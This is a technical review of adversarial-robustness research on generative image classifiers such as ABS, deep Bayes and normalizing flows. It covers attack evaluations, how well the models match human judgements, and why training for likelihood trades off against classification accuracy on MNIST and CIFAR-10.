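The evidence is weakest for $L_0$, where Schott and colleagues used only two attacks. One adds random black and white pixels and needed a median of 182.5 changed pixels to fool ABS. The other, the Pointwise Attack, starts from a corrupted image and undoes unnecessary changes one pixel at a time, which reduced the median to 22. It stops when undoing any single remaining change would restore the correct label, but a different and much smaller set of pixels might also fool the model.

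### Deep Bayes and the checks for hidden gradients

Deep Bayes has no latent search, so an attacker can compute gradients through the whole classifier. Li and colleagues attacked it with PGD and a variant that builds up momentum from earlier steps. To check for gradient masking, they also tried attacks without exact gradients. The table shows robust accuracy on MNIST at an $L_\infty$ distance of 0.3. GBZ and GBY are the versions whose decoder receives only the code.

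| Version | PGD | PGD with momentum | Substitute network | Estimated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GFZ | 4.0% | 9.0% | 43.0% | 68.2% |
| GFY | 2.3% | 6.7% | 46.6% | 55.9% |
| GBZ | 29.7% | 5.0% | 40.9% | 79.0% |
| GBY | 7.4% | 1.5% | 40.1% | 71.0% |

The PGD and estimated-gradient figures come from 1,000 random test images. In a separate PGD experiment, GBZ had an accuracy of 30.8% and the others 5.5% to 8.9%.

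Under PGD alone, GBZ looks far more robust than the other three versions. But the momentum attack cut its accuracy to 5.0%, below that of GFZ and GFY, so its apparent advantage depended largely on the choice between two closely related attacks. GFY, the version most similar to ABS, was 2.3% accurate under PGD, compared with 8% for ABS under all $L_\infty$ attacks. Neither design did well at this distance without rounding.

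In the substitute-network attacks, Li and colleagues trained an ordinary network to imitate deep Bayes, built adversarial examples against that network and tried them on deep Bayes. The table gives the strongest of these attacks, in which the attacker had the training images and the probabilities that deep Bayes assigned to them. An attacker who could only ask for labels did worse. The examples fooled the substitute networks almost every time at reasonably small distances, so the attacks themselves worked.

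Attacks without exact gradients did much worse against deep Bayes than attacks with them. They would be expected to do better if deep Bayes were merely hiding its gradients, so Li and colleagues conclude that gradient masking is unlikely to explain the robustness they measured. The comparison shows that the gradients were useful, but not that any attack made the best use of them. GBZ's fall from about 30% to 5% had already suggested that PGD did not make the best use of them.

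Li and colleagues also attacked the MNIST classifiers in $L_2$. GBZ was again clearly the most robust, but the other generative versions were about as robust as the discriminative classifiers. In an appendix, they found that shorter codes made GBZ and GBY more robust in $L_\infty$, which fits the idea that a narrow bottleneck leaves small pixel changes fewer ways to affect the label.

On the photographs of aeroplanes and frogs, robust accuracy under PGD at a distance of 0.05 was 83.9% for GBZ and 67% to 68% for the other three. Attacks with estimated gradients were again weaker, leaving accuracy at 95% to 96%. These figures are not directly comparable with those for MNIST, because the distance limit was one-sixth as large, there were only two classes, and Li and colleagues tested only the 1,577 images that every classifier had labelled correctly before the attack. So accuracy started at 100%,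 although about a tenth of all test images were misclassified without an attack. At a distance of 0.1, accuracy under the momentum attack was 37.6% for GBZ and 14% to 16% for the others.

### The 2020 re-evaluation of deep Bayes

An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Madry re-examined thirteen published defences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one, even though the designers of nearly all of them had already tried adaptive attacks. Wieland Brendel was also one of the developers of ABS.

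Deep Bayes was one of the thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues concentrated on GBZ, using the original code and trained models. They were suspicious because the original attacks had not brought accuracy to zero even at an $L_\infty$ distance of 0.5 on MNIST. An attacker can erase the digit at that distance, so an attack that leaves many images correctly classified must have missed adversarial examples.

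GBZ gave a wrong label 5% to 10% of the time when it classified the same unaltered digit repeatedly. These errors happened by chance, because GBZ randomly samples only ten codes per class and its score estimates therefore vary between attempts. At an error rate of 5%, an attacker who submits the same image 14 times has a better than even chance of getting at least one wrong label. Sampling more codes per class would reduce the errors but make classification slower.

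For each class, the GBZ score combines how well the decoder reconstructs the image, how typical the code is and how well the code predicts the label. Tramèr and colleagues' more important finding was that only the label term mattered for the decision, because the others hardly differed between classes. An attack that took this into account reduced accuracy to below 5%, at a distance of 0.3 on MNIST and about 0.03 for the CIFAR-10 version, which works on features from a discriminative network. With further adjustments, the attack also evaded the KL detector.

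This undermines the reason for expecting GBZ to be robust. A generative classifier is supposed to reject the wrong label because that label explains the image badly. In GBZ, however, the decoder never receives the label, and it could apparently reconstruct the image about as well from the codes for a wrong label as from those for the right one. The decision then depended on a small network that predicts the label from the code, which is effectively a discriminative classifier.

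The result doesn't carry over directly to ABS. The ABS score has no label term, so its decisions must come from differences in reconstruction and in how typical the codes are. Its latent search also starts from 8,000 codes, so chance errors from too few samples are probably less of a problem. But the evidence for ABS's robustness, like that for deep Bayes, came from attacks by its own designers. Tramèr and colleagues did not test ABS and left whether their attacks would work on it as an exercise for the reader. They also stress that breaking one implementation doesn't prove that the underlying idea has no merit.

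### Later tests of ABS

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) independently tested ABS in $L_0$ in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They ran the Pointwise Attack ten times on each image and allowed it to change up to 25 pixels. The table includes some adversarially trained networks, one of them trained on changes with a limited $L_1$ distance, which is the sum of the changes to all pixels.

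| Classifier | Accuracy with up to 25 changed pixels |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0% |
| Adversarial training in $L_\infty$ | 0% |
| Adversarial training in $L_2$ | 40% |
| ABS | 43% |
| Sparse Fourier defence | 45% |
| Binary ABS | 63% |
| Adversarial training in $L_1$ | 65% |

The ABS results agree well with the original ones, where the median distance was 22 pixels for ABS and 36 for Binary ABS. Accuracy at 25 pixels should therefore be a little below 50% for ABS and above 50% for Binary ABS. But the replication used the same attack, so a weakness in the attack would affect both tests equally. The table also shows that discriminative networks had caught up. Adversarial training in $L_1$ did about as well as Binary ABS, and in $L_2$ it came close to ABS.

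Results on the sparse Fourier defence are a reason not to rely on the Pointwise Attack alone. This defence compresses the image before a discriminative network classifies it, and it looked much more robust than an ordinary network under the Pointwise Attack. But when Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues attacked the complete system with a suitable gradient-based method, they needed to change a median of only 14.8 pixels, about the same as others had reported for an undefended network. Nobody seems to have tried a comparably strong $L_0$ attack on ABS.

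For $L_\infty$, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues took the ABS figures from Schott and colleagues. At a distance of 0.4, they list accuracies of 60% for Binary ABS, 0% for ABS and 7% for a network adversarially trained at 0.3. This supports the point that a limit of 0.3 favoured adversarial training. But a network trained at 0.4 had 90% accuracy at that distance under PGD, so Binary ABS loses its advantage when the network is also trained at the larger distance.

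*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) compares ABS with networks trained against several kinds of change at once, but it also takes the ABS figures from the original evaluation and describes them as upper bounds. Under the Boundary Attack in $L_2$, it lists 83% for ABS, 81.4% for a network with adversarial training in $L_2$ and 72% to 74% for networks trained against several distances. ABS therefore had almost no advantage on this one attack over a discriminative network trained for the same distance.

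Schott and colleagues promised to release their trained models so that others could attack them. As of 2026, however, no independent team appears to have published an adaptive attack on ABS. Its 80% accuracy under $L_2$ attacks has therefore apparently not been tested with the kind of attack that brought deep Bayes below 5%.

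## Whether its judgements match human ones

Robust accuracy measures how often attacks fail, but not what the successful ones look like. Schott and colleagues also claimed that the images that fool ABS make sense to people. By their definition, a model has solved MNIST only if it reaches 99% accuracy and its adversarial examples start to look as if they could belong to either class. For example, if ABS labels an altered 7 as a 1, a person should find the image ambiguous.

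"Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST" claims in its abstract that most adversarial examples for the ABS model move strongly towards the boundary that people perceive between the two digits, but elsewhere it claims only that many carry meaning. The evidence is a set of pictures. For one randomly chosen image of each digit, the paper shows the smallest $L_2$ change that fooled each model, and an appendix has more random examples for all three distances. The changes that fooled an ordinary network are almost invisible. Those that fooled the adversarially trained network are visible but hard to interpret, while many of the ABS images look like something between two digits.

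The random selection makes cherry-picking unlikely, but Schott and colleagues ran no human study. The attacks may have made the errors look more meaningful than they are. Latent Descent, for instance, blends the image with a picture of another digit, so the result resembles that digit even if a smaller, meaningless change would also have fooled ABS.

A direct test would mix the adversarial images for several models, hide which model each one fooled, and ask people which digits each image could be. If ABS and people share a boundary between digits, people's answers for each image that fooled ABS should be split between the original digit and the digit ABS mistook it for, and a change that makes people choose another digit should also change the ABS label.

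### Images on which two models disagree

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, compared ABS with eight other MNIST models by how well each predicted human judgements. Ordinary test digits are of little use for this because good models agree on almost all of them. Golan and colleagues therefore started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until two models, A and B, confidently disagreed. For the digits 7 and 3, they maximised

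$$\min\{\,p_A(7|x),\; 1-p_A(3|x),\; p_B(3|x),\; 1-p_B(7|x)\,\}.$$

At a value of 0.75, model A gives 7 a probability of at least 75% and 3 at most 25%, and model B does the opposite. At least one of the models must therefore disagree with people, however they judge the image.

Golan and colleagues selected 20 images for each of the 36 possible pairs of the nine models and added 100 ordinary test digits, making 820 images. Thirty people rated how likely each of the ten digits was to be present in each image, on a five-point scale from 0% to 100%. The ratings didn't have to add up to 100%, so people could give every digit zero. To let the models do the same, Golan and colleagues replaced each model's final step with one that gives each digit a separate probability.

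The table shows the average correlation between a model's probabilities and a person's ratings. It leaves out two discriminative networks, which scored 0.54 and 0.57 on all images. The kernel density model is a simple generative classifier that places a small Gaussian around every training image of a class and adds these Gaussians up.

| Model | All images | Controversial images | Ordinary digits |
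|---|---|---|---|
| ABS | 0.699 | 0.671 | 0.779 |
| Capsule network, classifying by reconstruction error | 0.643 | 0.566 | 0.912 |
| Kernel density model | 0.632 | 0.621 | 0.675 |
| Adversarial training in $L_2$ | 0.623 | 0.565 | 0.887 |
| Ordinary network, also trained on non-digits | 0.592 | 0.498 | 0.918 |
| Adversarial training in $L_\infty$ | 0.538 | 0.459 | 0.890 |
| Ordinary network | 0.516 | 0.434 | 0.919 |

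ABS predicted the human ratings best. When Golan and colleagues generated images that ABS and a discriminative network classified as different digits, the images almost always looked like the digit ABS had assigned. Images generated in the same way for two discriminative networks were usually meaningless patterns, which the networks confidently labelled as different digits.

The result is unlikely to come from a failed attack on ABS. Golan and colleagues had to estimate its gradients numerically, as Schott and colleagues did, but their optimiser still turned noise into an image of a digit, which ABS classified with high confidence. If the optimisation had failed, that confidence would have stayed low.

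Golan and colleagues checked other explanations. Ten separate discriminative networks, one per digit, did not produce more human-like results, so having one network per class is not enough. Neither did using features from a network trained on a large collection of photographs. Starting from real digits instead of noise did not change the models' ranking much. However, they judged these extra tests by looking at the images, without new participants. Training an ordinary network on letters, scrambled digits and pieces of photographs as examples of non-digits raised its correlation from 0.516 to 0.592, still well below that of ABS.

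On ordinary digits, ABS matched human judgements less well than every discriminative network did. It labels 99% of these digits correctly, so most of the gap must come from its confidence. One likely reason is the new final step, which converts each class score into a probability using the same scale and offset for all ten digits. Some digits are easier to reconstruct than others, so this step would make ABS less confident about some images that people find obvious. ABS's own softmax, which compares the classes with each other, might have done better.

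No model fully explained the human ratings. The average rating of the other participants predicted a person's answers significantly better than ABS did.

Golan and colleagues repeated the experiment with 60 people and small photographs from CIFAR-10, but left out ABS because it had reportedly failed on such images. The kernel density model, third on digits, came last. A hybrid network trained both to classify images and to model their distribution came first, with a correlation of 0.434, but on the controversial images alone it was not significantly better than adversarially trained networks. These results cast doubt on whether the advantage of ABS on digits would carry over to photographs.

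### When the digit changes but the label does not

A model can also differ from people by keeping its label after a change that would lead a person to choose a different one. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) studied such changes, which they call invariance-based adversarial examples, in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*. In an extreme case, a classifier that labels every image as a 7 is useless even though it is perfectly robust, since no change to the pixels alters its output.

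Less extreme classifiers can have the same problem. Suppose erasing the top stroke of a 7 changes 15 pixels and leaves a 1, while scattering 40 white dots over the image leaves a readable 7. A classifier that ignores every change of up to 40 pixels still labels the dotted image a 7, as it should, but it also labels the 1 a 7. If it ignores only changes of up to 10 pixels, it can label the 1 correctly but may misclassify the dotted image. No single limit works for both changes, because the number of changed pixels is a poor measure of how much the digit has changed.

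In the 2020 paper that retested ABS in $L_0$, Tramèr and colleagues showed that there is no easy way to find a better distance. If a distance placed every image closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class, one could classify perfectly by comparing each image with one reference image of each of the ten digits. Finding such a distance is therefore as hard as solving the classification problem.

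Tramèr and colleagues built their examples by taking a test image, such as an 8, and searching the training images of other digits for the closest match, allowing small rotations, shifts and resizing. They then copied over only the groups of pixels needed to change the digit. The successful changes altered a median of 25 pixels. For the $L_\infty$ examples, they moved every pixel towards an image of another digit by at most 0.3 or 0.4.

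The researchers made 100 images of each kind without targeting any particular model, and 40 people labelled them alongside unaltered digits. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new digit. By this measure, 55 of the $L_0$ images succeeded, as did 21 of the images with a limit of 0.3 and 37 of the images with a limit of 0.4. The table shows how often each model also chose the new digit for the successful images.

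| Change | Successful images | Ordinary network | ABS | Binary ABS | Adversarial training in $L_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L_0$, median 25 pixels | 55 | 80% | 58% | 47% | 56% |
| $L_\infty$ up to 0.3 | 21 | 33% | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| $L_\infty$ up to 0.4 | 37 | 51% | 18% | 8% | 16% |

ABS's labels matched people's less often than the ordinary network's did in every row, and Binary ABS's matched less often still. But the samples are small. At a limit of 0.3, ABS matched on three images and the ordinary network on seven. The $L_0$ comparison also depends on the baseline. In the 2019 version, Jacobsen and colleagues reported 54% for an undefended network, slightly below the 58% for ABS. The evidence that ABS misses many meaningful changes is clearer than the evidence that it misses more of them than an ordinary network, which is suggestive but not strong.

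Binary ABS misses faint strokes because it rounds the pixels. Jacobsen and colleagues show a 1 and a 4 that a person can easily tell apart but that become identical after rounding.

The squared error in ABS can have a similar effect without rounding. Suppose a faint stroke of 20 pixels, with a brightness of 0.3, turns a 1 into a 7. The decoder for ones leaves these pixels black, which gives a squared error of $20 \times 0.3^2 = 1.8$. The decoder for sevens makes them white, because it has mostly trained on bright strokes, and gets an error of $20 \times 0.7^2 = 9.8$. If both decoders fit the rest of the image equally well, the label remains 1 until the stroke's brightness reaches 0.5, whereas a person can see a 7 once the stroke stands out from the black background.

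These results also suggest that high robust accuracy can reflect disagreement with people. When one of the researchers edited images by hand with a limit of 0.4, people chose a new digit for 88% of them. A classifier that always agreed with people would have a robust accuracy of roughly 12% or less at this limit, because the standard measure counts the original label as correct. Binary ABS has 60%, so much of its robustness there is probably insensitivity to changes that alter the digit people see.

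A proof of robustness doesn't guarantee that a network will agree with people. Tramèr and colleagues tested a network with a proved robust accuracy of 87% at a perturbation size of 0.4, and it agreed with people on only 12% of the hand-edited images.

### Blur, fog and other ordinary corruptions

*MNIST-C* (Mu and Gilmer, 2019) tests for a more ordinary departure from human judgement, in which a model mislabels a digit that people can still read easily. It applies 15 corruptions to the MNIST test set, including noise, blur, fog and rotation, none of which were optimised against a particular image or model. The table gives accuracy for seven of the corruptions, and an average over all 15 calculated from the published results.

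| Corruption | Ordinary network | Adversarial training in $L_\infty$ | ABS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 97.3% | 44.6% | 98.1% |
| Impulse noise (random specks) | 95.2% | 57.5% | 97.1% |
| Zigzag line across the image | 91.8% | 70.1% | 96.2% |
| Motion blur | 93.7% | 93.5% | 82.5% |
| Translation (a shifted digit) | 56.3% | 53.8% | 50.2% |
| Fog | 91.7% | 65.2% | 52.1% |
| Stripe (inverted pixels down the centre) | 91.5% | 62.5% | 24.4% |
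| Average of all 15 | 90.7% | 78.8% | 81.4% |

ABS beat the ordinary network on only four of the 15 corruptions: the first three in the table and the dotted line. Its average was nine percentage points lower, and about three quarters of that gap came from the stripe and fog corruptions. ABS still had the highest average of the five alternatives to the ordinary network, three of which were adversarially trained.

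This is consistent with its robustness to small $L_2$ changes. Inverting just 100 black or white pixels is an $L_2$ change of 10, while the median change that fooled ABS in attacks was 2.3.

The squared error explains much of the pattern. Consider a pixel that is black in the picture of the correct digit but white in the picture of a rival. In a clean image the pixel is black, so the correct digit gets an error of 0 and the rival an error of 1. If a corruption raises the pixel's brightness to $b$, the correct digit's lead on that pixel falls to

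$$(1-b)^2 - b^2 = 1 - 2b.$$

At $b = 0.3$ the lead is 0.4, and above 0.5 the pixel favours the rival. What matters is therefore where a corruption falls and how strong it is:

- Even brightening reduces the lead on these pixels, but the correct digit keeps its full lead wherever it has ink and the rival has none, because white pixels stay white.
- Fog is uneven, and its brightest patches can favour any digit that has ink there.
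- Inverting a stripe turns a lead of 1 into a deficit of 1 on every pixel inside it where the two pictures differ. MNIST digits are centred, so the stripe covers many of the pixels that distinguish them.
- Specks and thin lines affect fewer of these pixels. Where both pictures are black, extra brightness increases both errors equally and doesn't affect the comparison.

Shifting a digit also produces a large error. If a vertical stroke three pixels wide moves three pixels sideways, it no longer overlaps the decoder's stroke, and the error includes both the ink in the new place and the missing ink in the old one. The VAEs were trained on centred digits, so learning codes that move a digit across the image would have done little to reduce their training error. But the ordinary network classified only 56% of shifted digits correctly, so this weakness is not specific to squared error.

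Squared error gives a good reason to expect ABS to fail on images with fog or the stripe, but other designs can fail on them too. A capsule network, which doesn't choose its label by squared pixel error, was only 16% accurate on fog and 30% on the stripe.

Mu and Gilmer checked by eye that the corruptions left the digits readable, but did not measure human accuracy. This check is probably good enough for most of the images, since they found that people could easily classify most of those the ordinary network got wrong.

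### What ABS shares with people

The three sets of results are easier to reconcile if we separate a model's confidence from the label it chooses. Golan and colleagues let people and models reject every digit, so ABS got credit for giving low probabilities to meaningless patterns. The other two tests counted only the chosen label. ABS may have had little confidence in its labels for the striped digits, as its offset softmax is meant to ensure, but Mu and Gilmer report only accuracy.

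There is therefore good evidence that an image ABS confidently labels as a digit usually looks like that digit to people, which is a narrower claim than the original one. The evidence also suggests that ABS and people draw the boundaries between digits in different places. ABS often keeps its label when a faint stroke changes which digit people see, and a stripe or fog often changes its label even though people can still read the digit.

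The original claim was based on the smallest changes that fooled ABS, and none of these studies asked people to judge the resulting images. Those images may well be ambiguous, but a model whose errors under small $L_2$ changes involve ambiguous images can still make obvious errors elsewhere.

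## Why good likelihood and good accuracy pull apart

A generative classifier is trained to model images, and correct labels are only a by-product. In *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, Ng and Jordan (2001) studied how this affects accuracy by comparing naive Bayes, which treats features as independent within each class, with its discriminative counterpart, logistic regression. With two classes, both compute a weighted sum of the features and choose the label by its sign. Naive Bayes gets its weights by estimating how common each feature value is in each class, while logistic regression adjusts its weights directly to predict the labels.

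With unlimited data, logistic regression has an error rate at least as low as that of naive Bayes, because it finds the best possible weights and could choose the same ones as naive Bayes. Suppose feature A points to the right label 70% of the time and feature B 80% of the time, independently of each other, but the data contain A twice. Naive Bayes gives each copy of A a weight of $\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$ and B a weight of $\ln(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.39$. When A and B disagree, the two copies of A outweigh B by 1.69 to 1.39, so naive Bayes follows A and is right only 70% of the time. Logistic regression can halve the weight of each copy and reach 80%. More data doesn't help naive Bayes, because its estimates are already correct and the mistake is in the independence assumption. Neighbouring pixels can cause the same problem because they are often near-copies of each other.

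Ng and Jordan showed that naive Bayes can approach its best error rate with fewer training examples than logistic regression, although that rate is higher than logistic regression's. With $n$ features, logistic regression needs on the order of $n$ examples, while naive Bayes may need only on the order of $\log n$. Naive Bayes estimates each frequency separately by counting. With yes-or-no features and $m$ examples per class, the chance that any of its $2n$ estimates is off by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $4n\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 m}$. Keeping this chance below 5% for an error of 0.05 requires about 2,200 examples per class with 784 features, and about 2,700 with ten times as many features.

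Accurate estimates guarantee accurate labels only if neither class is rare, no feature value is almost certain within a class, and the total score is seldom close to zero, where a small error could flip the label. The last condition holds, for example, if the features are independent within each class and a fixed share of them carry information about the label. In experiments on 15 standard datasets, naive Bayes often did better with little training data, and logistic regression caught up or overtook it as the training set grew. The exceptions were mostly very small datasets.

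The speed result doesn't apply to VAEs, which learn all their weights together instead of by counting. It doesn't even hold for a Gaussian model that allows correlations between all the features, which needs at least on the order of $n$ examples. The argument about unlimited data is more general, because training a model on labels could produce any decision rule that the same model reaches by modelling images. The two error rates are equal if the generative model is exactly right, so any extra error from generative training comes from errors in modelling the images.

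### The label is worth 3.3 bits

For photographs, Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, gave a simple reason to expect a large cost. The loss for an image and its label together splits into two terms:

$$-\log p(x, y) = -\log p(x) - \log p(y|x)$$

If the logarithms are to base 2, the terms measure the number of bits needed to describe the image, and then the label given the image. A model that ignores the label gives each of $C$ classes a probability of $1/C$, so its label term is $\log C$, or 3.3 bits for ten classes.

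The image term is far larger than the label term. Researchers usually report it in bits per dimension, the number of bits divided by the number of pixel values (lower is better). A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so at 3.47 bits per dimension it takes about 10,700 bits. The label accounts for 0.03% of the total, so getting it right barely improves the training objective. Describing the textures in photographs 0.1% more efficiently would save about 11 bits, three times as much as perfect knowledge of the label.

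A model that uses the label can have a worse loss than one that ignores it, because the penalty for a confident mistake has no limit. Suppose a model labels 80% of images correctly with near certainty, but on the rest favors a wrong class over the correct one by 20 bits. Its label term averages about 4 bits, more than the 3.3 bits it would average if it ignored the label.

The same limit applies to ABS, even though each of its VAEs trains on a single class and so can't ignore the label. Let $p_{\text{cat}}$ be a perfect model of cat photographs and $p_{\text{all}}$ the average of perfect models for all ten classes. For every image, $p_{\text{all}}(x)$ is at least a tenth of $p_{\text{cat}}(x)$, so using $p_{\text{all}}$ as the model of cats lowers the log-likelihood by at most 3.3 bits per photograph. If all ten VAEs were like $p_{\text{all}}$, each would be a nearly perfect density model,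 but the classifier could only guess.

The differences that decide the label are also small. A lead of 20 bits over every other class is enough for 99.999% confidence, and it is less than 0.2% of the image term. (Fetaya and colleagues give the necessary lead as about 6, which is the figure in base-10 logarithms.) A modelling error of this size anywhere in the picture can change the label. Suppose the frog model encodes green backgrounds in 30 fewer bits than the ship model, while the ship model encodes a ship's outline in 20 fewer bits. A ship in front of a green hillside then gets the label "frog". A discriminative network can learn to give the background less weight, much as logistic regression halves the weight of a duplicated feature.

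### Accuracy and likelihood in flow models

Fetaya and colleagues tested this with normalizing flows. A flow is an invertible network that turns an image into a latent code with as many entries as the image has values, and back again. Its log-likelihood is exact:

$$\log p(x|y) = \log p(z|y) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial z}{\partial x}\right|$$

The determinant accounts for how much the network stretches or compresses space around the image. In these experiments, all classes shared one network, and each class had its own Gaussian over codes. There is no ELBO, so a gap between the bound and the true likelihood cannot explain poor accuracy.

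| Dataset | Measure | Likelihood only | Added classification loss | Separate part for the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Accuracy | 96.9% | 99.0% | 99.3% |
| MNIST | Bits per dimension | 0.95 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | 56.8% | 83.2% | 84.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Bits per dimension | 3.47 | 3.54 | 3.53 |

On CIFAR-10, the best classifier was 27 percentage points more accurate than the model with the best likelihood, but its likelihood was worse by 0.06 bits per dimension, or about 180 bits per image. Losing 180 bits outweighs gaining at most 3.3, so training that only maximises likelihood would favour the less accurate model.

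The added classification loss changes this exchange rate. The training objective becomes

$$-\frac{\log p(x|y)}{D} - \log p(y|x),$$

where $D$ is the number of pixel values. Dividing the image term by 3,072 makes one bit of label information worth about 3,000 bits of image description. Raising the probability of the correct label from 10% to 80% saves 3 bits, which now counts as much as 9,200 bits of the image.

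The other repair gives the label its own part of the latent code. A few entries act like the raw class scores of a discriminative network, and the rest describe everything else in the image. Training can then put a heavy classification loss on those few entries without forcing thousands of others to separate the classes too. On CIFAR-10 this did slightly better than the added loss alone, and on MNIST it lost only a third as much likelihood. The results have no error bars, so the difference on CIFAR-10 may be due to chance.

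Fetaya and colleagues also tried to soften the penalty for confident mistakes while keeping likelihood training, for example by replacing the Gaussians with heavier-tailed distributions. This made no significant difference. They also tried combining the flow with a GAN, but the resulting model was very hard to train.

They found an even larger conflict in PixelCNN++, a model that predicts each pixel from the pixels before it. With likelihood training alone, it reached 3.05 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 but an accuracy of only 25.5%. A heavily weighted classification loss raised the accuracy to 85.8% and worsened the likelihood to 3.34. The likelihood-only PixelCNN++ was thus a better density model than the flow and a much worse classifier. (The two likelihoods are not exactly comparable, because the team padded the images for the flow with extra channels of noise.)

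### Why digits suffer less

Likelihood training alone gave the flow 96.9% accuracy on MNIST. Fetaya and colleagues explain the difference from CIFAR-10 by how much of an image remains unpredictable once its class is known. Most of the pixels in a new image of a digit can be predicted from the average image of that digit, whereas knowing that an image shows a cat doesn't determine the animal's pose, its position or the background. The flow encodes an MNIST image in about 970 bits, so the label's 3.3 bits are ten times as large a share as on CIFAR-10, though still only 0.3%.

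To test the explanation, Fetaya and colleagues replaced the black backgrounds of MNIST digits with greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs. The digits were as recognisable as before, but the images took 4.58 bits per dimension instead of 1.10. Accuracy stayed at 98%, although the new models, like the CIFAR-10 models, failed to detect that a blend of two images was unnatural. However, they report only models trained with the added classification loss. Testing the argument about $\log C$ directly would require training on likelihood alone and checking whether the busy backgrounds make accuracy collapse.

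### Nothing pushes the classes apart

Ardizzone, Rother and colleagues (2020) give the clearest comparison of training objectives in *Training Normalizing Flows with the Information Bottleneck for Competitive Generative Classification*. They trained the same invertible network on CIFAR-10 several times, changing only the loss. Each class again had a Gaussian in the space of codes, with a learned centre.

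| Objective | Accuracy | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of the image given its class | 38.3% | 4.81 |
| The same, with the class centres held apart | 60.0% | 4.83 |
| Image term and label term, equally scaled | 89.7% | 5.25 |
| Label term only | 91.3% | 17.27 |
| Ordinary discriminative network of the same size | 93.5% | – |

Likelihood training pulls each image's code towards the centre of its own class but doesn't push it away from the other centres. The centres therefore tend to drift together, and the network ends up modelling images in general. The label term adds that push by comparing the correct class with all the others. "Equally scaled" means dividing the image term by 3,072, which is almost exactly the weighting that Fetaya and colleagues used.

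Preventing the centres from merging raised the accuracy by 22 points and worsened the likelihood by only 0.02 bits per dimension, so some of the lost accuracy could be recovered with little effect on likelihood. Training on the label term alone produced a good classifier but a useless density model, which needed 17.27 bits per dimension when storing the raw pixel values takes only 8.

### The class weights of Binary ABS

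The weights on the class scores of Binary ABS are a much smaller correction of the same kind. Schott and colleagues searched for the weights that gave the best accuracy on the training images. The weights range from 0.96 for the digits 1 and 5 to 1.06 for the digit 3, and four of the ten are exactly 1.

Suppose an image scores −200 as a 3 and −205 as a 5. The weights change these scores to −212 and −196.8, so the label switches from 3 to 5. A weight above 1 lowers a negative score. In this example, the search produced such a weight for the model of threes because that model tends to win too often.

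Ten weights can only correct scores that are too high or too low for a whole class. They can't make the ship model's score depend less on green hillsides. On MNIST such a small correction was apparently enough, and ABS without rounding reached the same 99.0% accuracy with no weights.

### VAEs on CIFAR-10

Schott and colleagues mention only briefly that a preliminary version of ABS reached 54% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set. Li and colleagues report just as briefly that two versions of deep Bayes, GFZ and GFY, stayed below 50%, which is one reason they tested only aeroplanes and frogs.

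In *Class-Incremental Learning with Generative Classifiers*, van de Ven, Li and Tolias (2021) trained a separate VAE for each class, aiming for a classifier that could learn new classes one after another without forgetting the old ones. They scored each image by importance sampling, using 10,000 codes from the encoder.

| Classifier | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| ABS | 99.0% | 54% |
| Deep Bayes, GFZ and GFY | over 98% | under 50% |
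| One VAE per class (van de Ven and colleagues) | 93.8% | 56.0% |
| Discriminative network (van de Ven and colleagues) | 98.2% | 82.1% |

Three teams thus got similar results on CIFAR-10 despite finding the code in different ways. More careful scoring doesn't seem to solve the problem. Van de Ven and colleagues got 50.9% with one code per class, 54.6% with ten and 56.0% with 10,000, so a longer latent search probably wouldn't have improved ABS's accuracy much either.

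The VAEs were weak models of photographs. When van de Ven and colleagues trained a discriminative network only on pictures that the VAEs had generated, it labelled 13.7% of real CIFAR-10 images correctly, barely better than guessing. The same experiment on MNIST gave 85.9%. Perhaps surprisingly, the VAEs themselves classified 56% of real photographs correctly. Better models help to some extent, since a classifier with a single Gaussian per class, applied directly to the pixels, got only 38.4% right.

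### How much is the objective and how much the model

For flows, the training objective explains nearly all of the accuracy gap. In the experiment by Ardizzone and colleagues, the flow trained for likelihood was 55 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary network. Training the same flow on the label term instead recovered 53 of these points, which leaves about two due to the limitations of an invertible network.

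The division is less certain for VAEs, because none of the three teams trained its CIFAR-10 VAEs with an added classification loss. Schott and colleagues suggested flows as one way to improve ABS, but the flow that Fetaya and colleagues trained for likelihood reached 56.8%, hardly more than the 54% of ABS. Changing the flow's objective added 27 points, which suggests that the objective is the larger problem for VAEs too.

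In one exception to this pattern, Li and colleagues report 72.4% accuracy for a version of PixelCNN++ with much deeper networks than their VAEs, at least 22 points above GFZ and GFY. This result is hard to reconcile with the 25.5% that Fetaya and colleagues got from the same family of models. Fetaya and colleagues let the label affect only the last step of each pixel's prediction, so how the label enters the model may matter as much as the model's size.

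The two causes are also linked. A perfect density model would classify as well as possible whatever its training objective. The objective does harm only because a limited model can't avoid every error, and the objective determines which errors it makes. More powerful generative models have since narrowed the gap, although some, such as the classifier in *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (2025), still get extra training after the likelihood stage.

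## Why likelihood fails to reject bad inputs on natural images

A generative classifier that mislabels many photographs could still be useful if it gave the inputs it mislabels unusually low scores, because it could then reject them. The likelihood-based rejection rules of deep Bayes rely on this, but they detected few attacks on photographs, possibly because the VAEs were weak. The flows that Fetaya and colleagues trained with an added classification loss are a fairer test, since they are good density models and label 83% to 84% of CIFAR-10 correctly. But these flows accepted every image the team made by blending two photographs.

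### A wrong label barely lowers the score

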